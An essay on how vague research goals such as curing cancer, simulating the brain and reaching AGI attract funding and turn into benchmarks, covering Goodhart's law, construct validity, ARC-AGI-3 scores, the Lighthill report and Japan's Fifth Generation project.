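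Bailar returned to the question with Heather Gornik in 1997 and found that the cancer death rate in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970. But the rate had peaked in 1991, and by 2022 it had fallen by about a third, according to the American Cancer Society, mainly because fewer people smoked, doctors found some cancers earlier, and treatment improved. The 1971 law deserves some credit for the better treatment and earlier detection, but less for the decline in smoking, which owed much to taxes, warnings and indoor smoking bans.

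Other measures lead to different conclusions. *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* puts American cancer deaths in 2018 at nearly 610,000, compared with the 330,000 a year that a senator cited in 1970. The country had become much larger and older, so the increase alone does not show that the program failed. The institute's own fact sheet, *The 1971 National Cancer Act*, describes the original vision of a broad program to speed up research and its use in patients as "largely realized". Henrekson and colleagues judge the same program against the goal of a cure by 1976 and list it among failed or overrated missions.

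The most valuable result was one nobody had promised. Biologists had linked the cancer-causing ability of a chicken virus to a single gene, called an oncogene. According to *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer*, Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus showed in 1976 that such genes come from normal genes in the animal's own cells. Cancer could therefore start when a person's own genes went wrong, without any virus. The finding earned them a Nobel Prize in 1989. This genetic account of cancer led to drugs aimed at particular molecular faults, although tumors often become resistant to them (Pierotti 2017, *The molecular understanding of cancer*).

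Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* that the virus programs contributed directly to this change, even though it overturned the assumption behind them. In 1982 James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, similarly called the program's reputation for failure "unfair". Baker quotes Watson in his history and adds that the program's tools and methods later helped scientists study AIDS. Baker had managed the institute in those years and had a reputation to defend, but Zinder's committee had also wanted to keep the supply of standard materials.

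It is harder to say how much of this depended on the 1971 law. The virus programs were already seven years old when Nixon signed it. One of the most important spin-offs was a method for joining DNA from different sources. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces it to a grant application that Paul Berg sent in 1970 to the American Cancer Society, a private charity. The Act sped up research on tumor viruses, but Berg had the idea before Congress voted.

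### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. In January 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each of which could expect up to €1 billion over a decade. The project's planners promised a better understanding of the brain, new treatments for brain disease and new kinds of computers. More than 80 institutions joined. Laboratories could take part because they studied mice, ran supercomputers or designed chips, and none had to say what would count as a simulated human brain.

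The dispute came within a year. In 2014 the project's leaders left cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behavior, out of the plan for the core project's next phase. More than 150 scientists sent an open letter to the European Commission in July, and hundreds more signed later. They called the project too narrow, demanded an independent review, and threatened not to apply for the project's partner funding if the Commission refused. The leaders replied that the project was mainly about building computing tools for neuroscience. The proposal had supported both sides' interpretations, and the Commission had funded the project through an information technology program.

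A mediation committee led by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of a German research center, reported in March 2015 that the project's leaders and the Commission had both exaggerated what the project could achieve, which damaged its scientific credibility. The committee recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and changing how the project was run. The project's board had already voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee to which Markram belonged. From then on, simulating a whole human brain was no longer the project's main focus.

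The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. Its scientists published thousands of papers and mapped about 200 brain regions in a three-dimensional atlas. They also built two large computers with brain-inspired designs, and computer models that surgeons have tested for planning epilepsy operations. Many of these tools remain available through a public research platform, but nobody simulated a human brain. As with the virus programs, the shared tools outlasted the idea that had attracted the funding. A plain proposal for an atlas and a computing platform might have produced the same tools with less conflict, though it might not have raised as much money.

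### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A large budget doesn't automatically change what people study. The economist Kyle Myers measured how scientists respond when the NIH sets aside money, usually $2 million to $3 million, for a narrow topic such as brain tumors in children. He compared each call for proposals with scientists' earlier work to estimate how much they would have to change their research. He then inferred from who applied how much money scientists would accept in return for making that change.

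*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to change the content of their research by 30%, more than any common NIH grant pays. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a fairly small change would take an extra $1 million a year, about four times the usual funding. Similarity to a scientist's earlier work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on that decision as being at the 80th percentile.

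Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. But the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), finds that targeted funding attracted more productive scientists, whose output may more than cover the extra cost.

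These results suggest one reason researchers relabel their work. A narrow call is close to the earlier work of only a few people, and everyone else has to make a difficult switch to a new topic. Thousands of scientists already do work close to a call for research on "cancer" or "the brain", and they can qualify by rewriting the first page of an application. If so, a vague goal attracts people easily but does little to change what they work on. This is an inference, since Myers studied only narrow calls, but it fits the Human Brain Project, whose partners could join without agreeing on a common problem.

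Sudden growth in funding also causes problems when it stops. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Laboratories had trained many young scientists during the boom, and these scientists now competed for money that was no longer growing. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from 30% to 12%, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Scientists in that position have reason to propose safe projects, while supporters of a bold mission usually want risky ones.

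### Spending on AI in 2026

At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets. Alphabet, which owns Google, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Together, that is roughly $500 billion, or about as much every twelve hours as the Human Brain Project spent in ten years. Some of the money is not for AI, since Amazon's total also covers warehouses and satellites, but data centers and their chips account for most of the growth in spending.

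Critics of AGI attribute these sums to its promise. Eryk Salvaggio, writing for Tech Policy Press, describes investment in the companies that build AI as "heavily dependent" on claims of progress toward AGI. The clearest support for this view is that OpenAI named AGI as its purpose when it had no product to sell. When it announced the Stargate data centers in January 2025, with a planned $500 billion over four years, it promised American jobs, national security and AGI. This resembles the technique Eisenberg described, because a senator who cared only about jobs could support the project without having any opinion about machine intelligence.

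The largest spenders give different reasons for their spending. Amazon justified its 2026 plan by pointing to demand for its existing services and to opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. It has had an in-house team with AGI in its name, but it did not base its case to shareholders on reaching AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that he wanted to build computing capacity early in case "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, arrived soon. If it took longer, he said, Meta would use the computers for its existing business. By this account, the goal of superintelligence affects how much Meta builds and how soon, while advertising revenue limits the loss if superintelligence turns out to be far off.

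An investor can fund AGI without believing in it, because the same data centers can also be used to sell cloud computing and chatbots. Companies would have built many of them for those products even without the goal of AGI, and no published accounts show how much of the spending was for each purpose. The spending that depends most on AGI is probably whatever exceeds what current customers would support.

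### What AI researchers wanted

The researchers had mixed feelings about the goal. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people responded. About 20% were students, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. A little over half were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

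When asked to choose, 77% of respondents put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of "the direct pursuit of AGI", which the other 23% preferred. In a separate question, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the systems of 2026 existed, so that forecast is out of date. Newer systems may have had less effect on the answers to the first question, because it concerns what people value.

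The 77% figure is weak evidence, because respondents volunteered and chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical systems. The sample also includes few of the people who decide how to use the largest computers.

A much larger survey supports this. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed replies from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, collected in the summer of 2024. Asked for their biggest worry, 10.6% named malicious use, 7.1% named jobs and 5.1% named hype. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, which features prominently in public talk about AGI. The usable replies came from about 4% of the almost 100,000 people invited. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, though it is hard to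 say which way that would skew the results.

### Has AI research become narrower?

If AGI had pulled the field toward one aim, research should have become less varied. In 2020, Joel Klinger and colleagues analyzed the text of AI papers in a large online collection and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing in the preceding years. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and had more influence. They were more often about deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, and less often about health applications or the social effects of AI.

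In a 2023 *Science* paper, Nur Ahmed and colleagues found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index used a broader list of notable models and attributed nearly 90% of those released in 2024 to industry. These figures count who builds the models and are a weaker guide to which questions researchers ask, because research can be varied within one company or uniform across many universities.

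More recent evidence on topics is mixed, because research can converge on one method while covering a wider range of subjects. Rajiv Movva and colleagues studied about 17,000 papers on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that half of the first authors in 2023 had come from parts of computer science outside language research. These newcomers were rushing toward the same method, but they brought new questions, and papers about the models' effects on society multiplied.

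Many researchers also doubt that the dominant method is enough. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who chose to answer the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they apply explicit rules to explicit facts. Yet the report describes this kind of formal reasoning as considerably less in vogue than generative AI.

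### Rival explanations

Thousands of computer scientists switched to language models within a year or two without each being paid $4 million, which is surprising given Myers's results. The most likely reason is that switching had become easy. Companies offered models that anyone could use, and a researcher who knew how to program could start an experiment the same afternoon. By contrast, a cancer biologist who switches from leukemia to brain tumors may need new animals, new equipment and years of training. The models also worked on problems that other methods had failed to solve for decades, and scientists follow methods that work whatever the official goal is.

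The timing supports this explanation. Deep learning took over image recognition after 2012, when a neural network won a photo-labeling contest by a wide margin. The contest had an exact score, and general intelligence was not among its stated goals. The winning team trained its network on graphics chips designed for video games, which suited neural networks partly by luck. As models grew, research came to depend on hardware that few universities could afford. AAAI gives this as one reason more researchers now work in companies. Profit then strengthened the trend, because a company that owns the chips has a strong incentive to prefer research that uses them.

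These causes would have concentrated AI research even if nobody had coined the term AGI. They explain less well why anyone paid for the early work. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence in 2010, before deep learning was commercially proven, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges and nothing to sell. In both years, investors interested only in likely profits had easier choices. The goal of AGI probably made the most difference then, when founders had to seek funding with a promise instead of results, much as Lasker did in 1970 with the conquest of cancer. By 2026 the companies had customers, and most of the spending was for other reasons.

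## How a vague goal turns into benchmarks

Founders who raise money on a promise eventually have to show progress toward keeping it. Nobody can measure the distance to AGI directly, so researchers measure something else in its place, called a proxy. In AI the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems.

To make a benchmark, researchers choose tasks that seem to require the ability they care about, such as school mathematics problems for reasoning. They set a scoring rule, often the share of answers that exactly match a key, and publish a ranking of systems. Developers then try to improve their systems' rank. By then, few people are still thinking about the choice of tasks, even though it determined what "reasoning" means on that ranking. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which are qualities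 that a tester infers from results rather than observes directly. Temperature was once a construct of this sort. Physicists now have a theory of heat to check their thermometers against, but nobody has a comparable theory of reasoning.

### From machine translation to shared tests

Language researchers began to adopt common tests after a public embarrassment. In 1964 the US agencies funding machine translation research asked a committee what they were getting for their money. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, concluded in 1966 that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and that useful results were not in sight. American funding for the field then nearly stopped for years.

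One member, the psychologist John B. Carroll, ran an experiment for the report in which readers rated translated sentences on how easy they were to understand and how much of the original meaning they kept. These ratings turned part of the argument about whether machines could translate into a comparison of scores.

Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous," he wrote, as quoted in a presentation published by IEEE (2021). According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, Pierce reasoned that listeners guess much of what they hear, which is why, on a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that a general speech recognizer would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge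 of the language. He also complained that researchers were collecting experiences instead of running experiments. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition work for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

In the mid-1980s, funders found an answer to this kind of criticism, called the common task method. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Fred Jelinek of IBM and Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Every team trains its system on the same public data and attempts the same prediction, and a referee scores the entries. Researchers who had updated their results twice a year could now test a new idea every hour. The method came almost twenty years after the ALPAC report, so Pierce was hardly the only cause, but it directly addressed his charge that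 glamour had deceived the field.

In speech recognition the score was usually the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with other words, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the speaker actually said. If someone says "recognize speech" and the system writes "wreck a nice beach", it has replaced two words and added two, so the error rate is 4/2, or 200%. The formula treats all words alike, so dropping "not" from a doctor's instruction counts as one error, the same as dropping "the".

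The measure was crude, but it worked. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system transcribed recorded telephone calls with no more errors than professional transcribers. Decades of small gains on narrow tests had produced much of what Pierce thought would require human intelligence. These tests often lacked a pass mark, but they had a measure and a judge, and everyone knew that fewer errors were better.

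### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Problems start when people use a proxy to make choices. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and part of this effect occurs even when nobody cheats.

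Suppose that 100 AI systems each have a benchmark score P and a true quality Q, the thing the buyer wants. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, assume that they follow a bell curve together, and let their correlation be 0.6. The expected quality of a system with a given score is then

E[Q | P] = 0.6 × P

The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.6 × 2.5, or about 1.5. Anyone who takes the ranking at face value overestimates the winner by a full standard deviation. Choosing the winner is still sensible, since a system picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. However, the winner will be worse than average about 4% of the time.

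If a developer instead picks the best of 10,000 systems, the top score rises to about 3.9 and expected quality to about 2.3. Quality keeps improving, but the gap between score and quality grows. The model also implies that a ranking is least informative at the top. Among the highest-scoring tenth of systems, the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.6 to about 0.3, so the difference between first and third place may mean very little.

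The calculation assumes that the bell curve holds even at the extremes and that the best systems follow the same straight line as the mediocre ones. It also assumes that the correlation stays at 0.6 while developers try to raise the score, which is the assumption most likely to fail. An example comes from LMArena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored about two standard errors above its true rating. Meta then publicized the second-place ranking of a version it had tuned for conversation, but the version that people could download came 32nd.

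The problem can also develop slowly, without bad faith. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the ones that don't. Over the years, the surviving methods come to suit that benchmark in particular, even if nobody trained a system on its answers.

### A museum of everything

Wayne and Jelinek used shared tasks to limit grand claims, but by the 2010s researchers were also using such tasks to support them. Raji and colleagues object to this later use. Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. Fei-Fei Li, who led ImageNet, described it as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects".

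Raji and colleagues compare this ambition with a 1974 Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He eventually opens a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. They argue that a dataset is also finite, and that particular people put it together for particular reasons. They say that anyone designing a benchmark for a general ability should choose its tasks based on a theory of that ability, but they found that these benchmarks were collections of whatever had been convenient. They cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had built ever better classifiers of irises and mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology.

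The history of GLUE supports them. Its designers published it in 2018, and within about a year AI systems had passed its estimate of human performance. Systems did the same on SuperGLUE, a harder version, in early 2021. Even then, few researchers thought that machines understood English as people do.

ImageNet scores generalized better. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues retrained 16 neural networks on 12 other collections of images and found that the networks with higher ImageNet scores nearly always did better on those too. A somewhat arbitrary set of photographs was a good proxy for skill at recognizing other photographs. Every test is finite, including a driving test, so finiteness alone can't show that a benchmark fails to generalize. Somebody has to check whether it does, and Raji and colleagues are right that people were claiming generality without checking.

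### How well do benchmarks measure what they name?

Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models, selected from 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at leading conferences in machine learning and language research. Twenty-nine experts examined the benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

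About 78% of the papers defined the quality they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness" in AI safety benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some or all of their questions from convenient sources, which can subtly distort results. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that answers them well may still struggle with harder numbers. Just over half of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

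Only 16% reported a statistical test or a margin of error when they compared models. If a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, or about 1.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about 3.5 points either way. Two models that score 80% and 82% could easily rank in the opposite order on another 500 questions of the same kind. Comparing them question by question narrows the margin, but a reader who sees only the two totals can't do that.

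The review covers academic benchmarks and leaves out those that companies publish without peer review. Judging validity is also partly subjective, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The counts are reliable enough to show that weak validation is common, but a difference of a few points between categories means little.

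The researchers judged GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid for school mathematics, but they thought its creators had not fully justified the step from "solves these word problems" to "reasons logically". Psychologists check such a step by testing whether scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Only about a third of the 445 papers compared their benchmark with others of its kind. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has since applied both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

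### Ten abilities and one score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors tried to choose tasks using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by studying which test scores rise and fall together across people. They divided intelligence into ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. A score of 100% means AGI, which they define as matching or exceeding the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult.

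GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. This profile would be strange in a person, because the ten abilities tend to go together in people. That is why a psychologist can learn a lot about someone from a few short tests. A few tests are an unreliable guide to a machine's other abilities, and Hendrycks and his co-authors partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately.

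They specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, and leave people to grade the results with the best tests available at the time. Developers can't train on the answers to a test that doesn't exist yet. But two graders may arrive at different totals for the same system, and nobody has the authority to decide which total counts.

The weights are a more serious problem. Suppose two systems both score 60% on eight of the ten abilities. On the other two, System A is perfect at mathematics but can't store new memories, while System B is middling at both.

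| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100% | 50% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 40% |
| Each of the other eight abilities | 60% | 60% |
| Total, every ability worth 10% | 58% | 57% |
| Total, mathematics worth 5% and memory storage 15% | 53% | 56.5% |

A small change in the weights reverses the ranking, and no experiment can show which weights are right, because the choice depends on a view about which abilities matter more. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose equal weights to emphasize breadth and acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would be severely impaired, and they advise publishing the whole profile of scores.

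Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores up in the first place, since a sum lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. The alternative is a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula is defined as the geometric mean, so a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati averages M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-5 drops from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%.

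The stricter measure penalizes gaps, as intended, but it depends on a new arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with 1% of full marks would have given the same system 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on one of the ARC tests, but this is weak support because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit.

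Every one of these methods ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities and no set of weights can reverse that. The scores are therefore good evidence that AI was improving between 2023 and 2025, but much weaker evidence of how far it still had to go, since that figure depends on choices that nobody can test.

### ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI series takes nearly the opposite approach. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill is a misleading sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. His first test used puzzles made of colored grids, in which the solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and must apply it to a new grid. Someone who has never seen such a puzzle can often solve it within minutes.

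Developers adapted to each version. The 2025 competition on the second version drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Its defining technique was a loop in which software repeatedly refines its attempt at a single puzzle. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. At its launch, every leading AI system scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

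GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% with notes alone and 99.9% with its hidden reasoning preserved. The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the other uses OpenAI's own tools. ARC Prize published results for both at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

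| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Hidden reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scores anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on two settings unrelated to the games. OpenAI's tools only let Astra keep its own earlier thoughts, as any human player would, so The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in treating the higher score as an artifact of the software. The lower score is still better for comparing companies, since all their models face the same conditions. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness, which makes 62.7% a reason for doubt.

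ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than people do. It tested about 500 members of the public to set a baseline, and Astra, with its reasoning preserved, used about half as many moves per level as the human median. But the AI was more expensive than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while the testers received about $13 per game plus a small bonus for each game they completed.

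ARC Prize treats the games as something an AGI should be able to do, so failing them would count against a claim of AGI, but even near-perfect performance can't establish one. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real problems lack. ARC Prize describes the aim of its series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and plans further tests as AI improves. A test built from the remaining weaknesses of AI will nearly always show a gap when it is published. The series is therefore useful to researchers looking for the next problem, but it doesn't indicate how many more tests there will be.

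### Easy questions, asked more than once

Most benchmarks score a system on its average accuracy, but a person deciding whether to hand over a task often cares more about whether the system will be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

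The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variations. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, but all five scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough. The same ability can therefore earn a perfect mark or a mediocre one, depending only on the scoring rule. The weakest model's scores under the strict and lenient rules were 80 points apart. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra did best under the strict rule, with 92.4%.

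Small failure rates add up in longer jobs. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A single-try score of 97% makes the system sound much closer to finished than a failure rate of almost half on the whole job does. The true failure rate could be higher or lower, because real errors are often not independent and an agent may notice and correct its mistakes.

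Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, keeping an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries and people would find such a failure absurd. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often AI fails at simple tasks in general, and the general failure rate is presumably much lower. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. These failures matter for definitions such as Legg's Minimal AGI, which rules out obvious gaps, because an average over thousands of questions can hide such gaps.

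### The case for benchmarks

Without benchmarks, people would have to judge AI mostly by demonstrations, which developers choose themselves. Face recognition had this problem until 1993, when an American government program called FERET introduced a shared database. Raji and colleagues recount that researchers had previously reported results on common images for few algorithms, so nobody could make an informed comparison between them.

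There is also evidence that years of competition on one test need not ruin it. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but their ranking barely changed, and gains on the old test corresponded to even larger gains on the new one. If developers had been exploiting quirks of the old images, as Goodhart's law would predict, the newer models should have lost their lead. Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. A benchmark can thus still show which system is better even when its scores no longer predict how well a system will do elsewhere.

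Fresh questions can also expose inflated scores. When researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, some models did much worse on them, and Bean and colleagues conclude that these models had probably been trained on the originals or something close to them. Finding this out took only a public claim about a known test and someone willing to write another version of it, not agreement on what reasoning is.

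An independent evaluator matters for the same reason. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the 99.9% score as proof that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3. According to The Next Web, ARC Prize published both scores the same day, and OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

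## Who decides whether a vague goal has been reached

ARC Prize could put OpenAI's 99.9% in context because it had written the test and announced the rules in advance. Nobody has that role for AGI. When a funder has to decide whether to keep paying for research toward a vague goal, or two companies sign a contract that depends on reaching it, someone has to choose a test, and that choice often determines whether the goal counts as reached.

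### The Lighthill report

By 1972 more and more British scientists were applying for money for AI research, and a group in Edinburgh was pressing for an American computer. The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked for an outside opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluid dynamics. He spent two months reading and consulting researchers. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

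Lighthill sorted AI research by its purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people at a particular job, such as reading printed characters or working out a molecule's structure. Category C covered computer models of the central nervous system. The letter B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Researchers in category B made devices and programs that mimicked human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye, without doing a useful job. Most of these programs operated in a miniature world, such as a chessboard or a table with colored blocks.

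Categories A and C each had a standard from outside AI. Automation (A) had to compete with ordinary engineering, and Lighthill pointed to an aircraft landing system whose makers had to convince regulators that it would fail less than once in ten million times. Models of the nervous system (C) had to agree with data from psychology and neurobiology. Category B had no such standard, and Lighthill thought its main justification was what it could contribute to the other two.

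He found disappointments everywhere, but the worst were in B. He singled out the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider, as the general cause. If a chess player has 30 moves available in each position, a program must examine 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences to look four moves ahead, and about 656 billion to look eight moves ahead. Programs coped only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, and Lighthill credited those people with the results. The best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at a county club. A general-purpose program, which he called the field's coveted long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

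John McCarthy, who had named the field in the 1950s, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that this scheme had no place for the field's main scientific work. He wanted to study how any solver, whether animal, person or machine, can represent information and solve problems. His example was chess, which seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". Someone who studies looking ahead for its own sake is neither automating a job nor modeling the brain, so Lighthill could count the work only as a bridge. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made a similar complaint in his reply to Lighthill and proposed that B should stand for basic research.

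McCarthy was right that Lighthill's definitions left out AI's own aim. But a funder who accepted that aim could still ask how to recognize progress toward it, and McCarthy had no general answer. He had bet £250 that computer chess would improve substantially by 1978, and he lost when the Scottish master David Levy beat the leading program that year. Giving programs a flexible grasp of chess patterns was a deeper problem, and he saw no way to set a date after which failure to solve it should count against the field. He also admitted that many researchers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes had published predictions for specific dates and been wrong. He himself judged AI "only moderately successful", so he and Lighthill disagreed mainly about the purpose of the results.

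Lighthill's own forecasts were mixed. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems in the twentieth century, and none appeared. But he was wrong about handwriting recognition, which fell in category A, where he considered the aims perfectly clear. He called it "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten checks.

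An introduction to the online edition of the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI, lasting almost a decade, among British academics and at the council. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major program until a review in September 1982. In 2020, the historian Jon Agar traced Lighthill's verdict to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Agar also found that the council had steered its supposedly independent reviewer beforehand. If so, the report may have justified doubts that officials already had, and some of the cuts might have come without it. American military funding for AI also tightened in the 1970s, after Congress pressed the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military use.

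### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The 1982 review contributed to the Alvey Programme, Britain's response to a Japanese project to develop new computers. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year project that year, to build what the ministry called fifth-generation computers. At a 1981 conference in Tokyo, its planners had described machines that would understand speech and pictures, converse in ordinary language and translate documents. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned American readers in a 1983 book that Japan could take over the computer industry.

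The engineering plan was narrower. The project's research institute, ICOT, would build a computer with about 1,000 processors working in parallel and programmed in formal logic. The computer was to make between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second. An inference is a small step of deduction, such as concluding from "every whale is a mammal" and "Moby is a whale" that "Moby is a mammal". Computers of the early 1980s managed perhaps 100,000 per second at best. The plan therefore had a measurable target, but a machine could meet it without being able to hold a conversation.

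By 1992 ICOT had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. The machines' speed reached roughly the lower end of the target range. An American panel led by Feigenbaum reported in 1993 that ICOT had made real progress in parallel computing but done little to advance AI. ICOT had dropped its goals for natural language or passed them to another institute.

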